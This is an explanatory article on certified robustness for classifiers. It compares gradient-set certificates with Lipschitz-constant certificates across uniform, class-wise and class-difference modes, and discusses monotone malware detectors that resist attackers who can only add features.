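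We can also measure the loss by comparing the areas of the sets of gradients. The smallest symmetric convex set that contains D is the convex hull of D and −D, a diamond with its tips at distance 2 on the axes. Its area is 8, whereas the triangle spanned by D has area 4. For example, the diamond includes the gradient (−2, 0), which would make h rise at rate 2 as the first coordinate falls, while no gradient in D makes h rise faster than rate 1 in that direction.

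*Relating Symmetrizations of Convex Bodies* (Brandenberg, von Dichter and González Merino, 2020) studies two ways to make a convex set symmetric. The minimum is the intersection of the set and its mirror image, and the maximum is their convex hull. Taking polar sets turns one into the other, so enlarging the gradient set D to the maximum of D and −D shrinks the certified region from Q to the minimum of Q and −Q.

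### Lengths that depend on the direction of travel

The loss comes from the rule that ‖−v‖ = ‖v‖, not from compressing a whole gradient set into a single number. A function that drops this rule but keeps the rest of a norm's structure is called an asymmetric norm. Cobzaş (2010), in *Functional analysis in asymmetric normed spaces*, traces the name to a 1968 paper by Duffin and Karlovitz. An asymmetric norm can give a nonzero vector v length zero, provided that −v has positive length.

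The standard example of an asymmetric norm on the number line is p(t) = max(t, 0), which equals the distance moved to the right and is zero for any movement to the left. Each asymmetric norm p has an associated ordinary norm, the larger of p(v) and p(−v), which here is |t|. In the one-dimensional example, the certificate δ ≤ 2 is the ball of radius 2 under p, and the certificate −2 ≤ δ ≤ 2 is the ball of radius 2 under |t|.

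The same construction works in any number of dimensions. Let p(δ) = max(ρ_D(δ), 0). The ball of radius r under p is Q, and the norm associated with p is ‖δ‖_D, the best norm derived above.

The one-sided Lipschitz constant of a function h is the smallest L for which h(y) − h(x) ≤ L·p(y − x) for all x and y. *A functional characterization of isometries between non-reversible Finsler manifolds* (Venegas, 2024) concerns spaces in which the distance from one point to another may differ from the distance back. For smooth functions on such spaces, the one-sided constant equals the largest one-sided size of the derivative, just as the ordinary constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient.

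If we measure changes with p, the one-sided constant of h is at most 1, and dividing the gap by 1 recovers all of Q. A single number therefore loses nothing, as long as the length used with it suits the classifier. This doesn't save computation, however, because finding p requires the support function of D.

### The gain in each direction

Take a direction u in which both support values are positive. Q contains multiples of u up to r/ρ_D(u), while the best norm stops at r divided by the larger of ρ_D(u) and ρ_D(−u). The reach therefore grows by the factor

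max(1, ρ_D(−u)/ρ_D(u)).

If the factor exceeds 1 along u, then ρ_D(−u) is greater than ρ_D(u), and the factor along −u is 1. So of two opposite directions, at most one gains. The triangle gives these values, with the reach in multiples of u:

| Direction u | ρ_D(u) | ρ_D(−u) | Reach of best norm | Reach of Q | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
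| (−1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (−3, 1) | 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 3 |

The last row leads to the corner (−1.5, 0.5). The other distant corner also has a factor of 3, and no direction has a larger factor.

When ρ_D(u) ≤ 0, Q is unbounded along u, but the best norm certifies only up to r/ρ_D(−u) in that direction, unless ρ_D(−u) = 0. For example, if h has the same nonzero gradient everywhere, Q is a half-space, but Q ∩ −Q is only the slab between the decision boundary and its mirror image on the other side of the input. Restricting D to a small neighbourhood of an input where the gradient isn't zero has a similar effect within that neighbourhood, because the gradients there are all similar.

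### Shape and position

A norm ball has to be centred on the original input, so Q can be asymmetric about the input either because of its shape or because the input lies off-centre within it. A classical theorem lets us separate these two effects for regions in the plane. *On Axial Symmetry in Convex Bodies* (Goenka, Moore and colleagues, 2023) recounts that every such region, if convex, contains a centrally symmetric part with at least two thirds of its area, provided we can choose the centre freely. Triangles are a worst case, since the largest such part of a triangle has exactly two thirds of its area.

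A symmetric region that could move freely would thus cover 1.33 of the example's total area of 2, while the best norm covers only 1. Of the area the norm misses, 0.67 is due to the triangular shape and 0.33 to the position of the input.

The input's position in Q also explains the factor of 3. Brandenberg and colleagues use a measure called Minkowski asymmetry, which is the smallest factor by which we must enlarge a region's mirror image for it to cover the region, given the best choice of centre. In d dimensions it ranges from 1, for symmetric regions, to d, for simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents). If the input lay at the best centre of Q, no direction could gain by more than this factor, which is 2 for a triangle. For an input away from that centre, the gain can be as large as we like if the edge of Q is very close on one side and far away on the other.

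### Why volume exaggerates the gain

Suppose Q = [−1, 2]^d, so each coordinate may fall by up to 1 or rise by up to 2. With a gap of 1, this region results if D contains, for each coordinate, one gradient with slope 0.5 and another with slope −1, both zero in every other coordinate. The best norm is ℓ∞, which certifies [−1, 1]^d. Q is 1.5 times as wide in every coordinate, so its volume is 1.5^d times as large. For d = 784, the number of pixels in a standard 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, the ratio is about 10^138.

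That number is correct, but it makes the gain look much larger than it is. No direction gains by more than a factor of 2, and many gain nothing. For example, there are 2^784 ways to move every pixel by the same amount, either up or down. If even one pixel goes down, the change has to stop at 1 in Q, as it does for the norm, so only the pattern that raises every pixel gains anything.

The ratio is so large because the gains in all the coordinates multiply. Extending a region by just 1% in every direction would multiply its volume by about 2,400 when d = 784. Moving the input off-centre has a much greater effect. *Arranging convex bodies for maximum intersection volume* (2026) cites an averaging argument by Stein, which shows that every convex region in d dimensions has a centrally symmetric part with at least 2^−d of its volume. For a centre chosen uniformly at random in the region, the largest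 part symmetric about that centre has on average exactly 2^−d of the volume, whatever the region's shape. So even if Q were a ball and the input a random point in it, the best norm would on average certify only about one part in 10^236 of the volume.

Eiras and colleagues avoid such numbers by using the proxy radius, which is the d-th root of the volume, up to a constant. For the box, the proxy radius grows by a factor of 1.5, which describes the change much better. In one of their experiments on CIFAR-10, replacing the best ball for each image with a fitted ellipsoid raised the average proxy radius from 1.117 to 1.772. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs with 3,072 colour values each, so the same ratio for a single image would multiply the volume by a number with more than 600 digits.

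When one certificate's region contains the other's, we can tell which is better without measuring their size. Eiras and colleagues call a certificate superior if its region strictly contains its competitor's, and Q is superior in this sense to every norm whenever the closed hull of D is asymmetric. Hong and colleagues use the same root of the volume under another name, but treat it as an auxiliary measure and not as a formal guarantee. The guarantee for the worst direction is the radius of the largest ball centered at the input that fits inside the region. For the box [−1, 2]^d, the ℓ∞ radius is 1, the same as for the norm's certificate.

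## What changes when there are more than two classes?

With K classes, a change to the input preserves the prediction only if none of the other K − 1 classes scores higher than the predicted class, A. The certified region is therefore an intersection, with one condition for each other class. So far, the condition for class i has come from D_i, the set of gradients of the score difference f_i − f_A. But bounding the gradients of the K scores that a network outputs can take less work than bounding the gradients of every difference between them. Petrov and colleagues describe three modes that group the gradients differently, each with a Lipschitz version and a gradient-set version.

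### Three ways to group the gradients

The uniform mode puts the gradients of all K scores into one set S. The change δ can then raise a rival's score by at most ρ_S(δ). It can lower the winner's score by at most ρ_S(−δ), because the step −δ from x + δ back to x raises that score by the same amount. If r is the smallest gap between the winner's score and a rival's at x, no rival overtakes the winner when ρ_S(δ) + ρ_S(−δ) ≤ r.

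The class-wise mode uses a separate set S_i for each score and compares each rival class with its own gap r_i. The class-difference mode uses the sets D_i. In the table, L_i is the Lipschitz constant of the score f_i, and L_iA is the Lipschitz constant of the difference f_i − f_A.

| Mode | Lipschitz condition | Gradient-set condition |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2L‖δ‖ ≤ r | ρ_S(δ) + ρ_S(−δ) ≤ r |
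| Class-wise | (L_i + L_A)‖δ‖ ≤ r_i for every rival i | ρ_{S_i}(δ) + ρ_{S_A}(−δ) ≤ r_i for every rival i |
| Class-difference | L_iA‖δ‖ ≤ r_i for every rival i | ρ_{D_i}(δ) ≤ r_i for every rival i |

The uniform mode certifies a smaller region than necessary when a class with a steep score is far behind. Suppose the input has one coordinate and the winner's score is constant. The runner-up has slope 1 and a gap of 1, and a third class has slope −9 and a gap of 90. The slopes in S run from −9 to 1, so the uniform gradient-set certificate requires 10|δ| ≤ 1 and certifies only −0.1 to 0.1. In effect, it combines the third class's slope with the runner-up's gap. The class-wise gradient sets certify −10 to 1, the whole harmless set. Even the class-wise Lipschitz certificate certifies −1 to 1.

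In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) points out that the condition for that class alone certifies an input against such an attack. The region it certifies can be much larger than the intersection of the regions for all rival classes.

The finer modes need more sets. With K classes, the uniform mode needs one set, the class-wise mode needs K, and the class-difference mode needs K(K − 1)/2, since reversing a pair of classes only mirrors its set. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the class-difference mode needs 499,500 sets, although the certificate for a single input uses only the 999 that involve the predicted class.

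### The ordering of the six certificates

The Minkowski sum of two sets, written S ⊕ T, is the set of all vectors s + t with s in S and t in T. Negating every vector in T gives −T, so S ⊕ −T contains every difference s − t. Because we can choose s and t independently, the largest dot product of δ with a member of S ⊕ −T is the largest for S plus the largest for −T. The class-wise condition therefore means that δ lies in the polar set of S_i ⊕ −S_A with radius r_i.

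At any input z, the gradient of f_i − f_A is ∇f_i(z) − ∇f_A(z), which is one of these differences. Hence

D_i ⊆ S_i ⊕ −S_A ⊆ S ⊕ −S.

A larger set has a larger support function and so a smaller certified region. The uniform mode also replaces every gap with the smallest one. The region therefore grows or stays the same from uniform to class-wise to class-difference.

The Lipschitz versions follow the same order in any fixed norm, and within each mode the gradient-set region always contains the Lipschitz region. In Petrov and colleagues' resulting ordering of the six certificates, the class-difference gradient-set certificate contains all the others, and the uniform Lipschitz certificate lies inside all the others.

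Their Example 2 shows how far apart the modes can be. A classifier with one input coordinate has two scores, each with a kink at x = 3:

- f₁(x) = 0.1x + 0.7 up to the kink, then 1.1x − 2.3
- f₂(x) = 0.3x + 0.1 up to the kink, then 1.3x − 2.9

At x = 2 the scores are 0.9 and 0.7, so class 1 leads by 0.2. The slopes are S₁ = {0.1, 1.1} and S₂ = {0.3, 1.3}. Subtracting every member of S₁ from every member of S₂ gives −0.8, 0.2 and 1.2. The largest, 1.2, limits increases in x to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167, and −0.8 limits decreases to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. But f₂ − f₁ equals 0.2x − 0.6 on both sides of the kink, so D₂ = {0.2} and the class-difference certificate contains every δ ≤ 1. This limit is exact because the scores meet at x = 3.

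Petrov and colleagues give the two gradient-set intervals on the right of the table below, and the formulas above supply the other four.

| | Uniform | Class-wise | Class-difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | [−0.077, 0.077] | [−0.083, 0.083] | [−1, 1] |
| Gradient set | [−0.167, 0.167] | [−0.25, 0.167] | (−∞, 1] |

The region never shrinks as we move right or down. The ordering doesn't determine what happens when we move right and up, but here the choice of mode matters more than the choice between a constant and a set. A plain Lipschitz constant for the score difference certifies four times as far to the left as the class-wise gradient sets do, and six times as far to the right.

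### Subtracting gradients at the same input

The class-wise certificate in Example 2 is small because the Minkowski sum includes combinations of gradients that never occur at the same input. The slope 1.2 is the rival's slope after the kink minus the winner's slope before it, and no input lies on both sides of the kink.

The two scores are 0.1x + 0.7 and 0.3x + 0.1, each with max(0, x − 3) added. A function added to every score cancels out of every score difference, so the predictions, the gaps and the sets D_i stay the same. But the added function does change the sets S_i. If we give it a steeper slope M, the class-wise interval shrinks to roughly 0.2/M on each side, although the predictions are the same for every M. Without the added function, each score has a single slope, and the class-wise and class-difference certificates agree.

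Subtracting the scores before bounding their gradients predates S-Lipschitzness. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) took the largest dual norm of ∇f_A(y) − ∇f_i(y) over all inputs y in a ball around x, with both gradients evaluated at the same y. Dividing the gap by this maximum gives a safe radius, as long as it doesn't exceed the ball's radius, and they chose the ball that gave the best result. They explained that this improves on separate constants for each score because, by the triangle inequality, the norm of a difference is at most the sum of the two norms and can be much smaller. The inclusion D_i ⊆ S_i ⊕ −S_A is the corresponding statement for sets.

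In their experiments, these gradient bounds were up to eight times smaller than bounds built from a global constant for each score. Only part of that reduction comes from subtraction, because their bounds also cover just a small ball instead of the whole input space. Weng and colleagues later gave a simpler proof and extended the result to ReLU networks.

Modern Lipschitz networks also use subtraction, usually in their last layer. Such a network computes features g(x) and obtains each score f_i as the dot product of g(x) with a weight vector W_i, plus a bias. If g has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ2 norm, then f_i − f_A has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖W_i − W_A‖₂. When the weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, this bound is √2 for every pair. The class-wise mode would use 1 + 1 = 2, so subtraction makes the radius 41% larger.

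*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) drops the requirement that the weight vectors be perpendicular. It keeps their lengths at 1 and divides each gap by the distance between the two vectors, which is 1 when they are 60 degrees apart. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, one network gained 4.80 percentage points in accuracy and 4.71 points in certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

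The new formula is tighter, but it also removes the requirement that the weight vectors stay perpendicular, which probably contributes to that gain. Under that requirement, training can't turn one vector without turning others, so learning one class disturbs what the network has learned about the rest. The vectors' lengths still need control, because Singla and colleagues found that unconstrained vectors often grew long, which made the certificates smaller.

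The radius r/(√2·L), where L bounds the whole vector of scores, isn't among the six. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), for example, uses it. Brau and colleagues and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) both give the radius for a general ℓp norm as r/(2^(1/q)·L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

This formula is a coarse class-difference certificate. The difference f_i − f_A is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position i, −1 in position A and 0 elsewhere. That vector has dual norm 2^(1/q), so every score difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2^(1/q)·L. The resulting radius can't exceed the one from separate constants for each difference, but it can be well above the uniform radius r/(2L). Comparing gradient sets only with the uniform Lipschitz certificate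 can therefore exaggerate their advantage over current practice.

### What a single shared set can gain

Swapping δ and −δ leaves the sum ρ_S(δ) + ρ_S(−δ) unchanged, so the uniform region is always centrally symmetric, even when S isn't. If δ has ℓ2 length 1, the sum is the width of S in the direction of δ, which is the distance between the two hyperplanes perpendicular to δ that touch S from opposite sides.

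The width of a set does not determine its shape. *Convex Bodies of Constant Width and Constant Brightness* includes the standard fact that averaging a convex set with its mirror image gives a symmetric set with the same width as the original in every direction, so replacing S with ½(S ⊕ −S) does not change the uniform certificate. *On convex bodies that are characterizable by volume function* (2019) adds that infinitely many convex sets of different shapes can share one width function. For example, a Reuleaux triangle (a triangle with bulging sides) and a disc both have the same width in every direction. A classifier whose gradients fill a Reuleaux triangle therefore gets the same circular region as one whose gradients fill a disc of equal width.

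If the width sum w(δ) = ρ_S(δ) + ρ_S(−δ) is positive for every nonzero δ, it is a norm fitted to the score differences, and it matches the uniform region exactly. Every difference s − t between members of S satisfies (s − t)·δ ≤ w(δ), so every score difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in this norm. The uniform gradient-set certificate therefore has an advantage only over norms that bound each score separately.

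The size of that advantage depends on how S lies around zero. Take a direction u, and let a = ρ_S(u) and b = ρ_S(−u). A norm that bounds the scores separately has to allow for the larger of a and b twice, once for the rival's rise and once for the winner's fall. The gradient set allows for each number once. Its reach is greater than that of the best such norm by the factor

2·max(a, b)/(a + b).

The factor is less than 2 whenever a and b are both positive.

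Many classifiers have scores that sum to a constant, such as probabilities that sum to 1, so the gradients of their K scores sum to zero at every input. If one score rises along u at the rate a, the other K − 1 scores together fall at the rate a, so at least one of them falls at a rate of at least a/(K − 1). Hence b is at least a/(K − 1), and by the same argument a is at least b/(K − 1). The factor is therefore at most 2(K − 1)/K, which is always less than 2. This means no gain for two classes, a factor of up to 1.33 for three and up to 1.8 for ten.

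If the scores don't sum to a constant, the factor has no upper limit. Suppose S is the interval [0.9, 1.1], so that all scores rise at nearly the same rate. Two slopes in S differ by at most 0.2, so the gradient set certifies changes up to r/0.2. A norm only bounds the size of each slope by 1.1, so it certifies changes up to r/2.2, which is one eleventh as large. However, we could subtract x from every score without changing any prediction. The slopes would then lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and a norm would certify as much as the gradient set.

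### When is the gain over every norm strict?

Petrov and colleagues prove in Proposition 10 that, for every norm, the gradient-set region contains the Lipschitz region of the same mode, whether uniform or class-wise. This is because each gradient set lies inside the norm ball that replaces it, so its polar set is at least as large as the ball's. The proof does not rule out that the two regions are equal.

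The main text of the paper goes further and describes the uniform and class-wise gradient-set certificates as larger than any Lipschitz certificate. This is false if "any" includes certificates that use class-difference constants, as the interval [−1, 1] in Example 2 shows. The paper also infers a strict gain from S ≠ −S, but here too the correct test is whether the closed convex hull of S is symmetric about zero.

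If the hull isn't symmetric, a and b differ in some direction, where the factor 2·max(a, b)/(a + b) exceeds 1. If the hull is symmetric, the norm max(ρ_S(δ), ρ_S(−δ)) gives exactly the uniform region.

For class-difference sets, the certified region depends on all the rival classes together. Suppose the input has one coordinate and the predicted class has two rivals, with D₁ = {1} and D₂ = {−1}. Each set is asymmetric and, on its own, gives an unbounded region: δ ≤ r₁ for the first rival and δ ≥ −r₂ for the second. If the gaps are equal, then r₁ = r₂ and the regions intersect in the interval from −r₁ to r₁, all of which the ordinary absolute value also certifies.

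The advantage of gradient sets over a norm depends on the gaps between the winner's score and its rivals' scores, as well as on the gradients. Let the winner's score be 0 and the rivals' scores be x − 2 and −x − 2, so that the winner has the highest score for x between −2 and 2. At x = 0 both gaps are 2, and gradient sets certify no more than a norm does. At x = 1 the gaps are 1 and 3, and gradient sets certify perturbations from −3 to 1, while a norm certifies only those from −1 to 1.

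This becomes a general test if we divide every gradient in D_i by the gap r_i and collect the results for all rivals in one set E. The conditions ρ_{D_i}(δ) ≤ r_i hold for every rival exactly when ρ_E(δ) ≤ 1. Several rivals therefore reduce to one rival with gradient set E and a gap of 1, so the earlier result applies. The best norm certifies Q ∩ −Q, and the gradient sets certify strictly more exactly when the closed convex hull of E isn't symmetric. In the example, E is {0.5, −0.5} at x = 0 and {1, −1/3} at x = 1.

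### A classifier with three sectors

Petrov and colleagues illustrate the modes with a linear classifier that divides the plane into three equal sectors. Its scores are the dot products of x with three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- v₁ = (0, 1)
- v₂ = (0.866, −0.5)
- v₃ = (−0.866, −0.5)

At x = (2, 0), the scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 are 0, √3 (about 1.73) and −√3. The classifier predicts class 2, whose score is √3 above class 1's and 2√3 above class 3's.

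When all the scores share one set, that set is S = {v₁, v₂, v₃}. The six differences between distinct members have length √3 and point in directions 60 degrees apart. Each gives a half-plane whose edge lies at distance √3/√3 = 1 from the input, and the half-planes intersect in a regular hexagon of area 3.46. The uniform ℓ2 certificate is a disc of radius √3/2 and area 2.36.

In the class-wise mode each score has only one gradient, so each Minkowski sum contains a single vector, v₁ − v₂ for class 1 and v₃ − v₂ for class 3. After we divide by the lengths, two conditions remain:

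−0.5δ₁ + 0.866δ₂ ≤ 1 and δ₁ ≥ −2.

They describe the entire sector in which the classifier predicts class 2, which is unbounded. No certificate could contain more.

| Certificate | Uniform | Class-wise | Class-difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.67 |
| ℓ2 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 3.14 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.61 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Gradient set | 3.46 | whole sector | whole sector |

The numbers are areas. The first three entries of the last column come from Lipschitz constants for score differences. Petrov and colleagues plot the uniform and class-wise certificates but leave out these constants.

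The ℓ2 entry in that column is a disc of radius 1, which is exactly the distance from the input to the sector's edge. Hein and Andriushchenko proved that their bound always equals the true distance for linear classifiers. The formula with a constant for the whole score vector also gives a radius of 1 here, because the constant is √1.5 and √3/(√2·√1.5) = 1.

A norm fitted to the score differences does much better than any of the three standard norms. The best such norm certifies Q ∩ −Q, the set of δ for which both conditions hold at δ and at −δ. This set is a parallelogram with an area of 9.24, more than two and a half times that of the uniform gradient-set hexagon. One of its corners is δ = (−2, 0), where the three sectors meet. The gradient sets also certify the rest of the sector, which no symmetric region around this input can cover.

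The class-wise mode works best on a linear classifier, where each score has a single gradient and no false combinations can arise. Adding √3·max(0, x₁ − 3) to all three scores changes neither the predictions nor the class-difference certificate, which still covers every horizontal change with δ₁ ≥ −2. But each score now has two gradients, and the class-wise gradient sets certify horizontal changes only from −0.67 to 2, a smaller range than the −2 to 2 certified by the best norm on score differences.

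## For which attackers does the larger region matter?

In the three-sector example, gradient sets certify an unbounded region, which is larger than any disc or square around the input. But most research on certified robustness assumes an attacker who may make any change of length up to ε in some ℓp norm. This attacker can pick the direction in which the certified region Q is narrowest, so it doesn't matter how far Q extends in other directions. Against this attacker, gradient sets and Lipschitz constants for the score differences give exactly the same radius.

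The proof takes two steps. Over all gradients g in D_i and all changes δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, the largest value of g·δ is ε·L_iA, where L_iA is the largest dual norm of any gradient in D_i. The whole ball therefore lies inside Q exactly when ε·L_iA ≤ r_i for every rival i, so the largest certified radius is

ε = the smallest value of r_i/L_iA over all rivals i,

which is the class-difference Lipschitz radius. Results for networks such as LipNeXt count the test images that a method certifies at one fixed ℓ2 radius. If those certificates already use the best constants for the score differences, replacing the constants with gradient sets won't certify a single extra image.

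### The radius in uniform mode

When all scores share one gradient set S, the certified radius can exceed the uniform Lipschitz radius r/(2L), where L is the largest dual norm of a gradient in S. The uniform certificate allows the score difference to have any gradient s − t with s and t in S, so the same argument gives the radius r/diam(S), where diam(S) is the largest dual norm of s − t. By the triangle inequality, diam(S) is at most 2L. For ℓ2, it is smaller than 2L unless S contains two gradients of maximal length that point in opposite directions. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, it can equal 2L even without such a pair. For example, with input changes measured in ℓ∞, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have dual norm 1, and their difference has dual norm 2.

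A Lipschitz constant for the score difference does at least as well. At every input, the gradient of f_i − f_A is the difference of two members of S, so L_iA can't exceed the diameter, and no gap r_i is smaller than r. These are the radii for the three-sector classifier at the input (2, 0):

| Norm | Uniform Lipschitz | Uniform gradient set | Class-difference Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.866 | 1 | 1.155 |
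| ℓ2 | 0.866 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.634 | 0.732 | 0.732 |

The last column equals the true distance to the decision boundary in each norm, so no method could certify a larger radius. For ℓ1, the uniform gradient set certifies a smaller radius than this because its diameter comes from classes 2 and 3, while the nearest boundary is with class 1.

### Attackers with asymmetric options

Let T be the set of all changes an attacker can make. The certificate covers T exactly when g·δ ≤ r_i for every rival i, every g in D_i and every δ in T.

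Suppose T is bounded and symmetric, meaning that it contains −δ whenever it contains δ. If T lies inside Q, it also lies inside Q ∩ −Q, which a suitable norm can certify too. If Q is symmetric, a norm can certify all of Q, whatever T is. So gradient sets can protect against an attacker whom no norm-based certificate covers only if the attacker's options T and the certified region Q are both asymmetric.

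Suppose an attacker may change the brightness of one pixel by up to 0.3, and the pixel starts at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightness can't exceed 1, so δ lies between −0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that the gradients of the score difference lie between −1 and 2. Brightening the pixel then raises the score difference by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and darkening it raises the difference by at most 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the worst rise is 0.3. If we used only magnitudes, we would multiply the steepest slope, 2, by the largest change, 0.3, and get 0.6. With a gap of 0.4, only the first calculation proves that the prediction is safe.

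The saving requires knowing both the upper limit on brightness and the signs of the gradients. Without the limit, we would have to allow a rise of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 from brightening, and without the signs, the same rise from darkening. The asymmetries also have to favour the defender. A pixel at 0.1 can brighten by the full 0.3, so the worst rise is 0.6 even with both pieces of information.

With many pixels, suppose that pixel j can fall by up to l_j and rise by up to u_j. For a single gradient g, the worst change moves each pixel to whichever limit raises the score difference more, which gives a total of

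Σ_j max(g_j u_j, −g_j l_j).

The certificate then uses the largest total over all g in D_i. A black pixel has l_j = 0 and a white pixel has u_j = 0. Most pixels in images of handwritten digits are black or white.

### Malware authors who can only add

The asymmetry is much stronger for malware. Many detectors inspect a program without running it and look for features such as the library functions it imports. A malware author can add imports that the program never uses, but removing one that it needs would break the program. The size of the change hardly matters because nobody looks at the file the way a person looks at a photograph, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out.

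The attacker's goal is also one-sided. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) lists malware, spam and financial fraud among the problems where attackers want only one kind of mistake. A malware author wants the detector to label malware as harmless and has no reason to want harmless files labeled as malware, so only inputs that the detector labels as malware need a certificate.

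Let h be the "harmless" score minus the "malware" score, and let T contain every δ whose coordinates are all zero or positive, however large. If some gradient g of h has a positive coordinate, adding enough of that feature makes g·δ larger than any gap between the scores, so the certificate can't cover T. If no gradient has a positive coordinate, g·δ is at most zero for every δ in T, so the certificate covers unlimited additions, whatever the gap.

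For example, suppose there are two features, the gradients of h fill the rectangle from (−1, −2) to (0, 0), and the gap is 1. The certificate covers all additions. It also covers removals if the amount removed from the first feature plus twice the amount removed from the second is at most 1. A norm-ball certificate can't cover adding more than 1 unit of the first feature, because it would also have to cover removing that much.

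A detector with this property is monotone, meaning its malware score never falls when a feature increases. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues proposed monotone detectors as a defence in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). They sorted yes-or-no features of Windows programs by the direction in which an attacker can easily change them. An imported function is easy to add but hard to remove, whereas a trusted company's digital signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain. They dropped features that an attacker can change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept 8 of 13 categories. They also merged imports that a program loads at the start with those it loads while running, since an attacker can swap one kind for the other.

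Incer and colleagues used boosted trees, whose scores change in jumps. A bounded gradient set can't describe these jumps, but monotonicity gives the same guarantee directly. Their detector caught 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, about 13% less than an unrestricted detector.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) made neural networks monotone in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* by setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. With ReLU between the layers, increasing an input can then never lower the malware score. They report that this cut successful evasions to almost 0% for malware and exactly 0% for spam, against an attacker who knows all the weights but can only add features. That restriction is common in research. They cite a survey in which nine of ten papers on evading malicious PDF detectors assumed it.

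The method doesn't carry over directly to classifiers with many classes. If every score has non-negative weights, each score's gradients have no negative coordinates, but the difference between two such gradients can have coordinates of either sign. Fleshman and colleagues cite a proof that a non-negative network with the usual softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, is equivalent to some unconstrained network.

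One of their malware networks, MalConv, also turned out not to be monotone. It reads a file's raw bytes and looks up a vector of numbers for each byte value. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that later studies evaded the non-negative version by appending content, and attributes the failure to this lookup step. MalConv pads every file to a fixed length with a special symbol, so appending a byte replaces a padding symbol's vector with that byte's vector. Some of the numbers that the non-negative weights multiply may therefore fall, even though the attacker only added to the file.

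### The price of monotonicity

A monotone detector can't count a harmless-looking feature as evidence that a program is harmless. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured the performance lost to this restriction on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained detectors on the first year, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them over the last 30 months. Five kinds of attack added up to 100 fragments of harmless apps to each malicious app.

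No attack evaded a monotone detector. The strongest attack uses knowledge of the model to pick the fragments that lower the malware score most. It evaded one of the earlier non-monotone detectors 64.4% of the time and the others at least 95.7% of the time.

The table gives F1 without any attack. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms.

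| Detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' own detector, needs a sign constraint only in its last layer. It turns each feature's text into a vector, passes every vector through the same small network, and keeps the largest value of each network output over all the features in the app. An extra feature can raise these maxima but never lower them, so non-negative weights in the last layer are enough to make the whole detector monotone. But in DeepDrebin, constraining only the output layer gave no protection, because added features could still lower the values that reached it. That version's F1 fell to 17.5, and the strongest attack still evaded it every time.

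Even without an attack, MalSets scored higher than ten of the twelve earlier detectors. Its advantage under attack was smaller when the monthly updates also included the attacked apps, because ordinary detectors learned from them. In one version of this test, the best unconstrained detector reached an F1 of 36.7, compared with 38.4 for MalSets.

A defender who could limit the number of additions might let harmless features count a little, as long as their worst total effect stayed below the gap. SEC-SVM, a linear detector, partly takes this approach by limiting the size of its weights. The strongest attack still evaded it 100% of the time, because the small effects of 100 fragments can add up.

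### When the assumed attacker is wrong

Gimenez and colleagues tested monotone networks on two sets of features for Windows programs. They attacked 200 correctly detected malware samples in eight ways and counted how many were still detected under every attack. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malware sample above a random harmless program.

| Features | Network | AUC | Resisted all attacks |
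|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | ordinary | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | monotone | 69.0% | 100% |
| EMBER (thousands) | ordinary | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER (thousands) | monotone | 87.4% | 71.5% |

The 40 features were chosen so that an attacker without the malware's source code could hardly lower them. EMBER, a standard feature set, includes byte histograms. Adding one kind of byte to a file lowers the share of every other kind, so an attacker who only adds content can still lower some EMBER features. The monotone network therefore has no guarantee on EMBER, where it resisted fewer attacks than the ordinary network. On the 40 hand-picked features, both networks resisted every attack, so monotonicity provided a proof of robustness but no measured gain in it, and greatly reduced accuracy.

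Gimenez and colleagues also designed a detector, ERDALT, for attackers whose changes aren't "add only". For instance, an attacker might replace a call to one Windows function, CreateFile, with its near-equivalent, CreateFileEx. This lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns combinations of counts like this sum from examples of attacks. Its first layer is linear and is trained to turn every observed change into a vector with no negative coordinates. The layers above it are monotone.

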